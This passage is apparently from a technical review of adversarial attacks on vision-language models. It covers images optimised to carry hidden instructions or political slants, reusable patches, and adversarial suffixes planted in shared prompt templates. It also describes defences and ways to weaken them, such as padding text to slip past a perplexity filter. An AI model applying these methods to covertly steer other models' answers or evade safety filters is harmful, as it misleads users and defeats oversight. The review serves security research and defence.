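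| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79% | 0 / 8 / 31% | 0 / 5 / 36% |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18% | 2 / 2 / 36% | 7 / 99 / 21% |
| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45% | 0 / 27 / 18% | 0 / 13 / 27% |
| Democratic bias | 0 / 15 / 38% | 0 / 37 / 15% | 0 / 10 / 37% |
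| Bitconnect | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |
| Web address | 0 / 11 / 22% | 0 / 9 / 25% | 0 / 1 / 31% |

The altered image increased the share of qualifying answers in 26 of 27 cases, all except negative sentiment on InstructBLIP. But the effect was far from reliable, averaging 46% on MiniGPT-4, 33% on InstructBLIP and 25% on LLaVA.

Zhang and colleagues describe all 12 results as comparable to typed instructions. The image did better than the typed instruction in 20 of the 27 cases, but much worse in some others, such as informal answers from MiniGPT-4 and positive or politically biased answers from LLaVA. InstructBLIP gave informal answers 99% of the time when a typed instruction requested them, but this figure is misleading. Only 13% of its answers were formal when formal ones were requested, so it seems to have answered informally in both cases.

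The image outperforms typed instructions by the most when the model hardly responds to those instructions at all. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the instruction asked for it and 21% of the time with the altered image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on image descriptions suppressed some abilities of the underlying language model, and that the image "unlocks" them. The results show that LLaVA can answer in Spanish without any change to its weights, but they compare a single handwritten sentence with an image optimised on 40 examples. Text optimised on the same examples might also have worked, and would be a better test of whether images have a special advantage.

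More capable models also give attackers a simpler option, which is to hide written instructions in the image. Zhang and colleagues could not do this because none of the three models could read even black text on a white background. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) finds that later and larger models could all recognise text embedded in a photograph of a tiger, and that the larger ones tested, including a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA and GPT-4o, could also follow it. An attacker may not need to optimise a soft prompt against such a model.

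### Whether the answers still fit the image

A slanted answer is useful to the attacker only if it still seems to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge whether each answer addressed the question and was relevant to the main object in the image. On average, 96–98% of answers passed when judged against the original image. No answers passed when the images were made with an earlier jailbreak method, which trains on a fixed set of harmful texts.

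Zhang and colleagues report sentiment and relevance separately, but some answers must have passed both tests. On MiniGPT-4, 44% of answers were positive under the positive meta-instruction, and about 96% were relevant under the sentiment meta-instructions, so at least 40% were probably both positive and relevant.

The relevance test is lenient, since an answer can be on topic and still be strange or wrong in its details. In one example, an image of a red apple carries a Democratic-bias meta-instruction. When the user asks what the colour represents, LLaVA's answer is "the redistribution of wealth". This is on topic, but many users would notice that something was wrong.

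Zhang and colleagues also compared the encoder's output for the original and altered images, using cosine similarity:

| Similarity to the original image | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Self-interpreting image | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary edits, such as compression or flipping | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The paper describes the similarity for self-interpreting images as slightly lower than for ordinary edits, but on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP it is closer to the value for an unrelated image. The perturbation evidently changes the encoder's output a lot, even though the answers usually stay on topic.

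### Smaller perturbations

The attack is much weaker at the limit of 16/255 that most of the other studies use. At this limit on MiniGPT-4, the positive meta-instruction succeeded in 26% of tests, compared with 18% for clean images, and the negative one succeeded in 27%, compared with 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting the perturbation's $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When the target was positive sentiment, a limit of 24 made 83% of the answers positive, compared with 26% when each colour value could change by at most 16/255. If MiniGPT-4's input is 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by 16/255 gives a norm of 24.3, so the two limits allow about the same total change. The attack probably did better under the $L_2$ limit because the attacker could concentrate the change where it was most useful.

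The rate was 25% with an $L_2$ limit of 6. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people notice perturbations of this size less than ones at 16/255. An attacker can make a perturbation subtle or highly effective, but these results do not include one that is both.

### New questions and new models

All the scores above come from the 60 test questions not used to make each image. But the same GPT-4 models wrote the training and test questions about the same photograph, so the two sets are probably similar in style and subject. Questions from real users would be a harder test. The attacker also has to optimise every photograph separately.

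To test transfer between models, Zhang and colleagues made images using a 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and tried them on five other models. The table shows how the results changed from clean images to altered ones.

| Model tested | Positive answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, smaller Vicuna version | 15 → 32% | 12 → 43% |
| MiniGPT-4, Llama 2 version | 26 → 44% | 5 → 35% |
| LLaVA | 13 → 47% | 3 → 12% |
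| InstructBLIP | 11 → 31% | 26 → 42% |
| GPT-4o | 28 → 23% | 5 → 6% |

The images worked on all four open models but not on GPT-4o. This is much better transfer than Bailey and colleagues found when the target was a fixed sentence, where the success rate was 0% in both directions between LLaVA and BLIP-2. They also optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, and it succeeded in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in none on BLIP-2. A change of sentiment is an easier goal than an exact sentence, and some clean images meet it by chance.

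The transfer rates are also somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues saved ten versions of each image during the optimisation and reported the one that worked best. An attacker could only identify this version by testing all ten on the victim's model. The selection may explain why images from MiniGPT-4 did better on LLaVA than images optimised on LLaVA itself, which scored 41% for positive and 5% for negative answers. Alternatively, the optimisation on LLaVA may have worked poorly.

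### Removing or detecting the hidden instruction

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning an image before MiniGPT-4 receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, Gaussian noise adds random changes, and DiffPure uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture. The team also tested a version of the attack with a visible patch, using a technique from Bailey and colleagues that moves the patch around during training.

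| Positive / negative answers | Self-interpreting image | Version with a visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44 / 33% | 54 / 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23 / 10% | 52 / 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66 / 32% | 55 / 32% |
| DiffPure | 23 / 11% | 25 / 18% |

For clean images, the rates are 18% and 16%. Compression and DiffPure therefore remove nearly all of the ordinary version's effect. The paper's text claims the same for Gaussian noise, but its table shows that positive answers became more common. The patch still works after compression and noise, but it is visible. DiffPure also removes most of the patch's effect, but it may distort images unlike those its generator was trained on.

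A service could also try to detect altered images. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's output for an image with its output for edited copies of it. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.86 for clean images and 0.61 for altered ones. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the scores for clean and altered images overlapped so much that the test would be of little use.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report better detection in *DE-FIVE*. Their method combines a measure of the image's frequencies with a measure of how the encoder's output changes when most of the image is masked. It compares the second measure with the average for 32 known malicious images. In tests on self-interpreting images, the detector scored a randomly chosen altered image higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 95% of the time, on both LLaVA-1.6 and Microsoft's Phi-3. An earlier detector,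 VLMGuard, did so 92–93% of the time.

The test had 300 altered images but only 25 clean ones, too few to estimate reliably how many false alarms the detector would raise among millions of ordinary photographs. Zhong and colleagues also did not test images that an attacker had optimised to avoid detection.

### In what sense the image is a soft prompt

Let $H(x)$ be the visual tokens for an image $x$. Ordinary prompt tuning and the self-interpreting image can use the same training pairs and the same loss:

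$$\min_{P} \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid [P; q_i]), \qquad \min_{\delta_v} \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid [H(x+\delta_v); q_i]).$$

In both cases, the optimised vectors stand next to the question and are still there when the victim asks a new one.

But an attacker can reach far fewer vectors through an image than by setting the embeddings directly. In the original LLaVA design, the trained matrix turns each patch's 1,024 numbers into the 5,120 that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes per token. All possible visual tokens therefore lie in a space with at most 1,024 dimensions, a fifth of the total, and the encoder cannot produce every combination of vectors within it.

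The pixel limit and the need to preserve the image's meaning restrict the choice further. An ordinary soft prompt leaves the rest of the input unchanged, but a self-interpreting image has no separate place for the hidden instruction, so its visual tokens have to convey both the picture and the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much each constraint lowers the success rate. One way to measure this would be to train an unrestricted soft prompt on the same 40 answers, place it beside the clean image and compare the success rates. The results for the Eiffel Tower suggest that the pixel limit may have the largest effect, but they come from one instruction and 20 questions.

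Images can also reproduce the effect of changes deeper in the model. A steering vector $v$ is a direction that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to make some behaviour more or less common. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, optimise an image so that the activations $h$ match those the vector would produce:

$$\min_{x} \sum_q \| h(x, q) - (h(x_0, q) + v) \|_2^2.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, LLaVA-1.5's preference for refusing requests scored 64 with an ordinary image. Steering vectors moved the score to 93 or 33, and optimised images moved it to 83 or 42. The optimised images lowered accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions by at most 0.1 points. This task is easier in one respect, because the image does not have to show anything in particular. *VISOR++* (2025) extends the method to a single image that reproduces the steering vectors of two different VLMs.

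### Preference Hijacking and reusable patterns

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, have a similar aim to Zhang and colleagues but train on pairs of answers. For each question, $y^+$ expresses the attacker's preferred view and $y^-$ the opposite, which is usually what the model would otherwise say. For a photograph of a city, $y^+$ might describe urban life as overwhelming and $y^-$ might describe it as vibrant. Preference Hijacking, or Phi, adapts a method for training language models on people's preferences:

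$$\min_{\delta_v} \; -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x+\delta_v, q)}{p(y^+ \mid x, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x+\delta_v, q)}{p(y^- \mid x, q)}\right).$$

Each fraction shows how much the perturbation has changed an answer's probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. With $\beta = 1$ and no perturbation, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the perturbation makes $y^+$ three times as likely and $y^-$ a third as likely, the loss falls to 0.11. If it makes both three times as likely, the loss stays at 0.69. Zhang and colleagues' loss would fall in this last case, because it depends only on the desired answer.

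At a limit of 16/255, Phi had a strong effect on LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they expressed the attacker's view:

| Average score | Clean image | Typed system prompt | *Image Hijacks* | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 4.00 |
| Pizza | 1.47 | 1.86 | 3.41 | 4.09 |
| Person | 1.06 | 1.04 | 2.72 | 4.13 |

The test questions were new, but each row comes from a single photograph. The score also rewards detail, so a short answer with the right slant could lose points. Phi also worked on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL.

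Lan and colleagues did not compare Phi directly with self-interpreting images. They argue that the model's ability to follow instructions limits what hidden instructions can do, which is true of prompt matching but not of a method that learns from GPT-4's answers. The *Image Hijacks* baseline also did better than the typed system prompt on all three photographs, which would be surprising if it was prompt matching with the same instruction. It may instead have been behaviour matching on the target answers, which would make it close to Zhang and colleagues' method.

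Phi's other advance is a pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph of a given kind. Lan and colleagues trained one pattern on 60 landscapes, then tested it on 60 new landscapes with new questions. They did the same with 50 photographs each of food and people. One version covers a quarter of the image with a square patch. The other shrinks the photograph and surrounds it with a border that takes up 44% of the image. On LLaVA-1.5, the patch scored between 3.4 and 4.3 and the border between 3.6 and 4.3, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 for clean images. On Llama 3.2, both scored around 4 or higher for landscapes and food but at most 2.6 for people.

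These patterns are much easier to see than a perturbation of 16/255, but they can be smaller. For landscapes on LLaVA-1.5, a patch covering 3% of the image still scored 3.9, and a border 14 pixels wide scored 3.45. Below these sizes the effect weakened quickly. A larger patch split into 36 small squares and scattered over the photograph scored 3.62.

Strong JPEG compression weakened all of these attacks. Lan and colleagues measured this by asking LLaVA to choose between the two opposing answers. For the city photograph, compression reduced the share of answers matching the attacker's view from 74% to 30%, compared with 19% for the clean image. For landscapes, the share fell from 53% to 33% with the border and from 45% to 35% with the patch, compared with 28% for clean images. A website that heavily compresses uploads would therefore remove most of the slant, but the photographs would lose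 visible detail.

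## GhostPrompt and MMAS: learned text prompts reused across images

Some websites share or sell prompt templates, often labelled with the model they suit. Someone who copies a template for reviewing photographs may use it with hundreds of images that the template's publisher has never seen. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who adds an adversarial suffix to such a template so that the model replies "I'm sorry", or other text the attacker has chosen, whatever image the user supplies.

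GhostPrompt optimises one text suffix to work with many images, whereas CroPA optimises one image to work with many instructions. The suffix consists of real tokens, so it reaches the model when the user pastes the template containing it into an ordinary text box. The attacker needs white-box access to create the suffix.

### An opponent that alters the images

Let $q$ be the template, $s$ the suffix and $T$ the target text. The objective is

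$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\delta_v} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, [q; s], T) \Big].$$

The image perturbation $\delta_v$ makes the target less likely, and the suffix is optimised to produce the target despite it. Suppose the suffix has a loss of 0.3 on a photograph of a beach. The attacker alters the photograph until the loss is 2, then adjusts the suffix to bring the loss back down. A suffix that worked only because of some detail of the beach would stop working as the photograph changed.

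Each iteration takes a signed gradient step on the suffix, and every $N$th iteration also takes a step on the image in the opposite direction. CroPA has the reverse schedule, with $N$ image updates for each prompt update. At the end, the attacker keeps the suffix and discards the altered images.

Nobody else sees these images, so they don't need to look normal, and any limit on $\delta_v$ only sets the strength of the opposition. Zeng and colleagues describe the image step as projected, which implies a limit, but they give no value for it and their pseudo-code has no projection.

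### Choosing real tokens with gradients

A small gradient step can move a vector slightly, but it cannot replace one token with another. GhostPrompt therefore keeps a table of scores $\theta$, with a row for each position in the suffix and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A method called Gumbel-Softmax converts each row into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\theta_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

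The model receives the weighted average of all token embeddings, $\sum_j w_j e_j$, at that position. The scores are continuous, so gradients can be computed for them.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the average is to a single token. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and we ignore the random term $G_j$, the weights at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%, a mixture unlike any real token. At 0.25 they are about 98%, 2% and 0%, so the model receives almost exactly the first token. If more of the second token would lower the loss, gradient updates raise its score, which can exceed the first token's after enough steps.

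The term $G_j$ is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. It makes the token with the largest weight vary from step to step, and each token has the largest weight with the probability that an ordinary softmax of the scores would assign to it. The optimisation therefore tries different tokens instead of settling immediately on the one that scores highest early on.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues had already used this method to fool text classifiers in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). They reduced one classifier's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%. A low loss on mixtures of tokens does not guarantee a low loss on real tokens, so they drew many texts from the final probabilities and tested each until one worked. GhostPrompt instead takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

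Lowering the temperature during optimisation can also reduce how much of its effect the attack loses when the prompt is rounded to real tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* describes an attack on language models that lowers the temperature from 2 to 0.1, and reports a 33-fold speed-up over GCG's token-by-token search. Zeng and colleagues do not report GhostPrompt's temperature or how much of the effect the final rounding removes.

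GhostPrompt adds two terms to the loss on the suffix. The first favours tokens the model would predict next, which makes the text more fluent. The second moves the prompt's representation towards the average of harmless instructions and away from the average of harmful ones. Removing the second term lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 6 points on average, while removing the fluency term hardly changed it. With neither term, the attack still succeeded in 48–56% of tests on three models, so most of the attack's effect comes from the main objective.

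### Success on new images

Zeng and colleagues optimised each suffix on 20 images by default, then tested it on photographs from MS-COCO and ImageNet. Each cell below gives GhostPrompt's ASR on MS-COCO, followed by the highest ASR among eight other methods.

| Target text | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 64 / 43% | 60 / 42% | 55 / 38% | 36 / 33% |
| "too late" | 58 / 42% | 55 / 37% | 51 / 36% | 34 / 30% |
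| "I'm sorry" | 62 / 46% | 60 / 41% | 55 / 35% | 32 / 28% |
| "This image is in black" | 57 / 45% | 54 / 43% | 52 / 40% | 35 / 31% |

GhostPrompt leads by 11 to 21 points on the first three models but by only 3 or 4 on LLaVA. The ImageNet results for these targets are within 4 points of those on MS-COCO. Zeng and colleagues report a relative improvement of "over 30%", so a rise from 43% to 64% counts as 49%.

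An answer probably only has to begin with the target to count as a success. In one of the paper's examples, where the target is "Yes", MiniGPT-4 answers that yes, it can see a bicycle, and then describes where the bicycle is parked. This answer would fail under Luo and colleagues' exact-match rule.

The rates for "Yes" are also hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the models say "Yes" when the template has no suffix. The rates for "Too late" are only slightly lower, and they are better evidence because hardly any question about a photograph has that answer.

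The experiments also lack a comparison with a plain-English suffix that asks for the target reply. The printed suffix for "Yes" is a string of unrelated words that includes "Yes" itself and two fragments containing it, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the answer. The closest comparisons are PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the prompt. They reached 25–46% in the tests above.

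The evidence for the opponent is somewhat better. Zeng and colleagues compared GhostPrompt with a version of GCG that optimises a suffix over several images. GhostPrompt led by more than 10 points for every number of training images from 1 to 100, but the two methods differ in how they search as well as in the images they use. In a further experiment, a suffix optimised on 1,000 ordinary images improved faster at first but levelled off well below GhostPrompt. Similarly, CroPA did better with five instructions than Multi-P did with a hundred.

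Zeng and colleagues also plotted the model's internal state at the first word of its answer. The states for different images were scattered with the plain template but formed a tight cluster with the suffix. They take this as confirmation that the suffix makes the model disregard the image. But answers that begin with the same word should have similar states at that word, so the cluster may only reflect the attack's success.

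GhostPrompt took about 70% less time to optimise than the other white-box methods. GCG has to run the model on many candidate replacements at each step, while GhostPrompt updates every suffix position from a single gradient.

Its suffixes transferred less well to other models. When Zeng and colleagues optimised them jointly on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, they outperformed the other white-box attacks on models not used in the optimisation, but had limited success on models with very different architectures and on commercial models such as GPT-4V.

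### The instruction stays the same

GhostPrompt's attacker makes each suffix for "a specific prompt template". The experiments change only the image, so they do not show whether a suffix would still work with a new instruction. A suffix made for "Are there any bicycles in this image?" might work by making "Yes" a more likely answer to that question, and have no effect after "What colour is the car?"

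This matters less for a shared template than for CroPA, because the user copies the question and the suffix together. But the attack could fail if the user rewrites the question or asks another one later in the conversation. Researchers could measure this by keeping the suffix and images fixed and replacing the template with similar and unrelated ones, as *Attention Hijacking* did for altered images.

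The soft prompt in *Attention Hijacking* produced its target with 98% of unrelated images, a much higher rate than GhostPrompt's. The models and targets differ, but Zeng and colleagues also say that being limited to real tokens is one reason their attack falls short of near-perfect success.

Restricting prompts to real tokens also gives defenders text to inspect. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds very unpredictable, cut GhostPrompt's ASR on MiniGPT-4 to 13%. Repeating the ordinary template several times diluted the strange text and raised the rate to 46%. A filter that scores short stretches of text separately might be harder to evade this way, but Zeng and colleagues did not test one. Warning the model to ignore malicious content left the rate at 58%, and splitting the text into different tokens left it at 54%.

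Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 on 100 attacked prompts paired with their correct answers lowered the attack success rate from about 60% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from about 92% to 65%.

### MMAS: two perturbations with the same aim

Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS) learns an image perturbation and a prompt perturbation that both make the target text more likely. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, presented it at the AAAI conference as a universal attack, with one pair of perturbations for all images and instructions. For images $x$ in a set $V$ and prompt embeddings $e$ in a set $Q$, the objective is

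$$\min_{\delta_v, \delta_t} \; \frac{1}{|V||Q|} \sum_{x \in V} \sum_{e \in Q} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, e + \delta_t, T) + \lambda R \Big], \qquad R = \| \nabla_{\delta_v} \mathcal{L} \cdot \nabla_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L} \|_2 .$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second term, $R$, is supposed to align the two gradients so that the perturbations reinforce each other. The attack also restricts the image perturbation to textures at particular scales, which is meant to help it work on different photographs.

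As printed, $R$ would do the reverse. The product of the gradients is 1 if both are (1, 0), but 0 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so minimising $R$ favours gradients that have nothing in common. The product is also undefined unless the gradients contain the same number of values, and those for an image and a prompt embedding normally don't. The pseudo-code includes $R$ in the updates, but the update formulas in the paper's text use only the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, so it is unclear whether $R$ had any effect.

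### What the MMAS scores measure

Most of the results are similarity scores rather than success rates. Fang and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into vectors, to measure the cosine similarity between each output and the target "I am sorry". The table shows the average over four kinds of task on MS-COCO. The image-only attack is the stronger of the two attacks they compared with MMAS.

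| Similarity to "I am sorry" | Unaltered input | Image-only attack | MMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Flamingo | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Unaltered inputs score between 0.32 and 0.53 on the individual tasks, although the models presumably did not produce apologies. Unrelated short texts evidently get fairly high similarity scores. BLIP-2 therefore reaches more than half of its 0.85 score before any attack, and MMAS adds 0.39. The image-only attack also produces most of that gain.

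An average similarity does not determine a success rate. LLaVA's 0.88 could come from 82% of outputs matching the target exactly and the rest resembling ordinary answers, with a similarity of 0.36. It could also come from every output having a similarity of 0.88 and none matching exactly. Liu and Lao separated disturbing an answer from inserting the attacker's text for this reason, and found that disturbance was far more common in their tests.

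An earlier attack by an overlapping group shows how much the measures can differ. *Pandora's Box* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported an average similarity of 0.80 between Flamingo's captions on MS-COCO and the target. It also reported a 51% success rate for captions on the same model and dataset under CroPA's criterion.

Fang and colleagues report success rates in two places. On OpenFlamingo, MMAS reached 89% and CroPA 83%. The CroPA figures match those Luo and colleagues published for "I am sorry", so they probably come from that paper rather than a new run. MMAS has a harder task than CroPA because it uses the same perturbation for every image, but an easier one if it also changes the prompt during the test, which CroPA does not.

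The other success rates are for commercial models attacked with examples made on LLaVA. MMAS reached 41% on Gemini 2.0, 38% on GPT-4o and 50% on Claude 3.5, compared with at most 9% for CroPA. The gap is large, but the similarity scores reported with it are odd. Almost all of CroPA's attacks failed, and its outputs have an average similarity to the target of only 0.08 to 0.13. Failed attacks should leave answers about as similar to the target as ordinary answers, which score at least 0.25 in the main results. The two sets of results probably use different targets or scales, but the paper does not explain the difference.

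More worrying, the main results show MMAS scoring exactly 0.050 above the stronger image-only attack on all four tasks in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the weaker image-only attack scoring exactly 0.030 below the stronger one. The transfer results contain similar constants, such as Flamingo's score falling by exactly 0.045 on every task when the perturbation made on MS-COCO is applied to computer-generated pictures. Separate measurements would not produce such regular differences to three decimal places. Until someone reruns the attack, these figures are not usable evidence that MMAS is better than an image-only attack.

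The settings also conflict. The perturbation limit is given as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, and the running time is given as either 6 minutes or 12 hours.

### An attacker with only queries

Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the victim's model but cannot see its gradients or output probabilities. They estimate gradients by adding random noise to a perturbation and measuring how the loss changes. If the noise raises the loss, the attacker adjusts the perturbation in the opposite direction.

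This requires a value for the loss, and their loss is the negative log-probability of the target text, which an attacker who receives only text cannot calculate. The *Pandora's Box* attack assumes almost the same attacker but avoids the problem because its loss is the similarity between the model's written answer and the target, which can be computed from text alone. Liu and colleagues used 70,000 queries on a patch of 64 by 64 pixels that they pasted onto every image. MMAS could use the same loss for its image perturbation.

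Another problem is that the prompt perturbation is a vector added to the prompt's embedding, which users of a hosted service cannot change. Fang and colleagues do not describe a way to turn the vector into words.

They also give two accounts of how this vector is used. In the same sentence, they write that the perturbation "is applied only during training" and that the final attack uses it on all prompts. The algorithm returns both perturbations, which fits the second account.

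If the attack keeps the prompt vector, the attacker must control the software that runs the model, and the commercial results cannot come from the full method. If it discards the vector, the attack may fail because the image perturbation was trained to work with the prompt perturbation. Suppose the model produces the target when the two perturbations' effects add up to more than 1. Joint optimisation might stop at 0.6 for each, a total of 1.2. Without the prompt perturbation, the total is 0.6 and the attack fails. CroPA optimises its perturbations against each other to prevent this dependence.

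An experiment that removed one part of MMAS at a time gives some idea of how much the text contributes. On LLaVA with computer-generated pictures, the similarity was 0.87 for the full method, 0.69 without the text attack, and 0.82 for the stronger image-only attack. If these figures are right, MMAS without its text is worse than the attack it is meant to improve on, so an attacker who cannot deliver the vector would do better with the image-only attack.

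Optimising an image and text to work together makes more sense when the attacker can deliver both. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that first optimises an image without any text, then optimises the image together with a text suffix. The person making the harmful request submits both, so each can depend on the other. The attack succeeded in 96% of tests on MiniGPT-4 but transferred poorly to other models, apparently because the nearly meaningless suffix affects each model differently.

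*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a real word instead of an embedding vector. The attacker learns one image perturbation and one replacement word on an accessible model, then applies both to the inputs of models that match images with captions. Anyone who can edit the caption can insert the word, even without access to the victim model's embeddings.

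## SafetyReminder and robust image encoders: two kinds of defence

Developers can also optimise a soft prompt to protect a model. In *SafetyReminder* (AAAI 2026), Tang, Xin and colleagues train one that makes a VLM refuse partway through a harmful answer.

Tang and colleagues noticed that a model under attack often gives harmful instructions and then warns that the activity is dangerous or illegal. Safety-related words appeared mostly at the beginning and end of responses. They call this "delayed safety awareness", and infer that the attacks suppress a model's tendency to refuse without removing it.

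### A soft prompt inside the answer

SafetyReminder inserts four learned vectors after the first part of the model's response, so the model's next words can depend on what it has already written. Lester and colleagues put their soft prompt before the input, and Schwinn and colleagues put theirs after the instruction.

The VLM stays frozen during training. A harmful example consists of an image $x$, a request $q$ and the opening $r$ of a harmful answer, and the target is a refusal $y$. A harmless example has an image $x'$, a question $q'$ and the first $k$ tokens of a good answer $a$, and the target is the rest of that answer. With $P$ as the soft prompt, the objective is

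$$\min_{P} \; -\log p(y \mid x, q, r, P) \; - \; \log p(a_{>k} \mid x', q', a_{\le k}, P) \; + \; \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

The first term trains the model to break off a harmful answer, and the second trains it to continue a harmless one as if nothing had been inserted. The third uses a linear classifier that Tang and colleagues had already trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal state. This term is low when the state after the soft prompt falls on the correct side of the classifier's boundary. The researchers used only 512 examples, half of them harmful.

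When the model is in use, the software temporarily appends the soft prompt after every 16 tokens and reads the classifier's score. If the score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays and the model continues from there, ideally with a refusal. Otherwise the software removes it.

Both kinds of loss contribute to the defence. On LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate (ASR) over four of the tests was 78% without a defence and 6% with the full method. Removing the classifier term raised the ASR to 20%, and removing the two text terms raised it to 75%. The model evidently does not always refuse when the classifier labels its internal state as harmful.

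### Harmful requests and ordinary questions

Tang and colleagues used three sets of harmful requests. The SPA-VL test set comes from the same collection as their harmful training examples. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench include cases where the harmful part is in the image and the typed text is harmless. They also used three optimised attacks: ImgJP alters the image, GCG adds a suffix to the text, and BAP alters the image and rewords the request. They judged the responses with LlamaGuard 3, a safety classifier.

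| ASR without / with SafetyReminder | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 46 / 1.5% | 1.5 / 0.4% |
| FigStep | 75 / 2.6% | 27 / 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58 / 13% | 13 / 1.3% |
| ImgJP | 87 / 4.4% | 97 / 8.0% |
| GCG | 94 / 5.0% | 79 / 9.0% |
| BAP | 97 / 4.0% | 82 / 9.0% |

SafetyReminder had the lowest average of the five defences compared. But ASTRA, a defence that steers the model's internal activations, did better on ImgJP for both models, at 3.4% and 2.8%.

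*The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives some evidence that it matters where the soft prompt is inserted. On LLaVA-1.5, a soft prompt placed before the input had an ASR of 3.9% on harmful requests, close to the 3.2% for one trained on the same data but inserted into the answer. On altered images, the ASR was 62% for the prompt placed before the input and 3.6% for the one inserted into the answer. Position may not explain the whole gap, because only the version inserted into the answer used a detector.

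The defence affected ordinary use only slightly. In the AAAI paper, scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, barely changed (27.9 to 28.0 on LLaVA and 52.3 to 52.6 on Qwen2-VL). The share of ordinary questions refused rose from 2.3% to 3.7% on LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% on Qwen2-VL. The 2025 version lowered Qwen2-VL's score from 59.0 to 55.8 and slowed generation by about a tenth.

The detector raises false alarms more often than these refusal rates suggest. In the 2025 version, it flagged about 55 of 400 harmless prompts (14%), as calculated from its accuracy and recall on those prompts and 400 harmful ones. LLaVA refused fewer than 2% of the MM-Vet questions. The two rates come from different sets of questions, but the soft prompt probably lets many ordinary answers continue after a false alarm, as it was trained to do.

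Neither version reports an attack that adapts to the defence. An adaptive attacker would optimise the image with the soft prompt and classifier in place, to get a harmful answer while keeping the classifier's score low. Gradients can pass through both components, so the low success rates above may not hold against such an attacker. Someone who runs an open-weight model could leave the soft prompt out, so the defence is mainly useful to hosted services. But the code is public, so an attacker could train a similar soft prompt and optimise images against it.

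### Test-Time Safety Alignment

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) protects text-only models by changing the instruction's own vectors. It runs a new optimisation for each instruction, whereas SafetyReminder learns one soft prompt and reuses it.

Let $h(X)$ be the harmfulness of the model's response to the prompt embedding $X$. OpenAI's moderation service scores the response from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, and $h$ is the highest of these scores. The service provides no gradient, so the method estimates one from random changes $U_i$ to the embedding, much as MMAS does:

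$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h(X + \mu U_i) - h(X)}{\mu} \, U_i .$$

Suppose the original response scores 0.6. If one random change raises the score to 0.7 and another lowers it to 0.4, the next step moves away from the first change and towards the second, with twice the weight on the second. The method keeps the embedding's direction close to the original and stops when the score falls below 0.1. With $N = 8$, each step requires nine responses.

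On 2,000 adversarial requests, the number of responses that the service flagged as harmful fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3. It also fell to 0 for two other models, but only from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3, the smallest model. The optimisation took 12 to 28 seconds per prompt on average.

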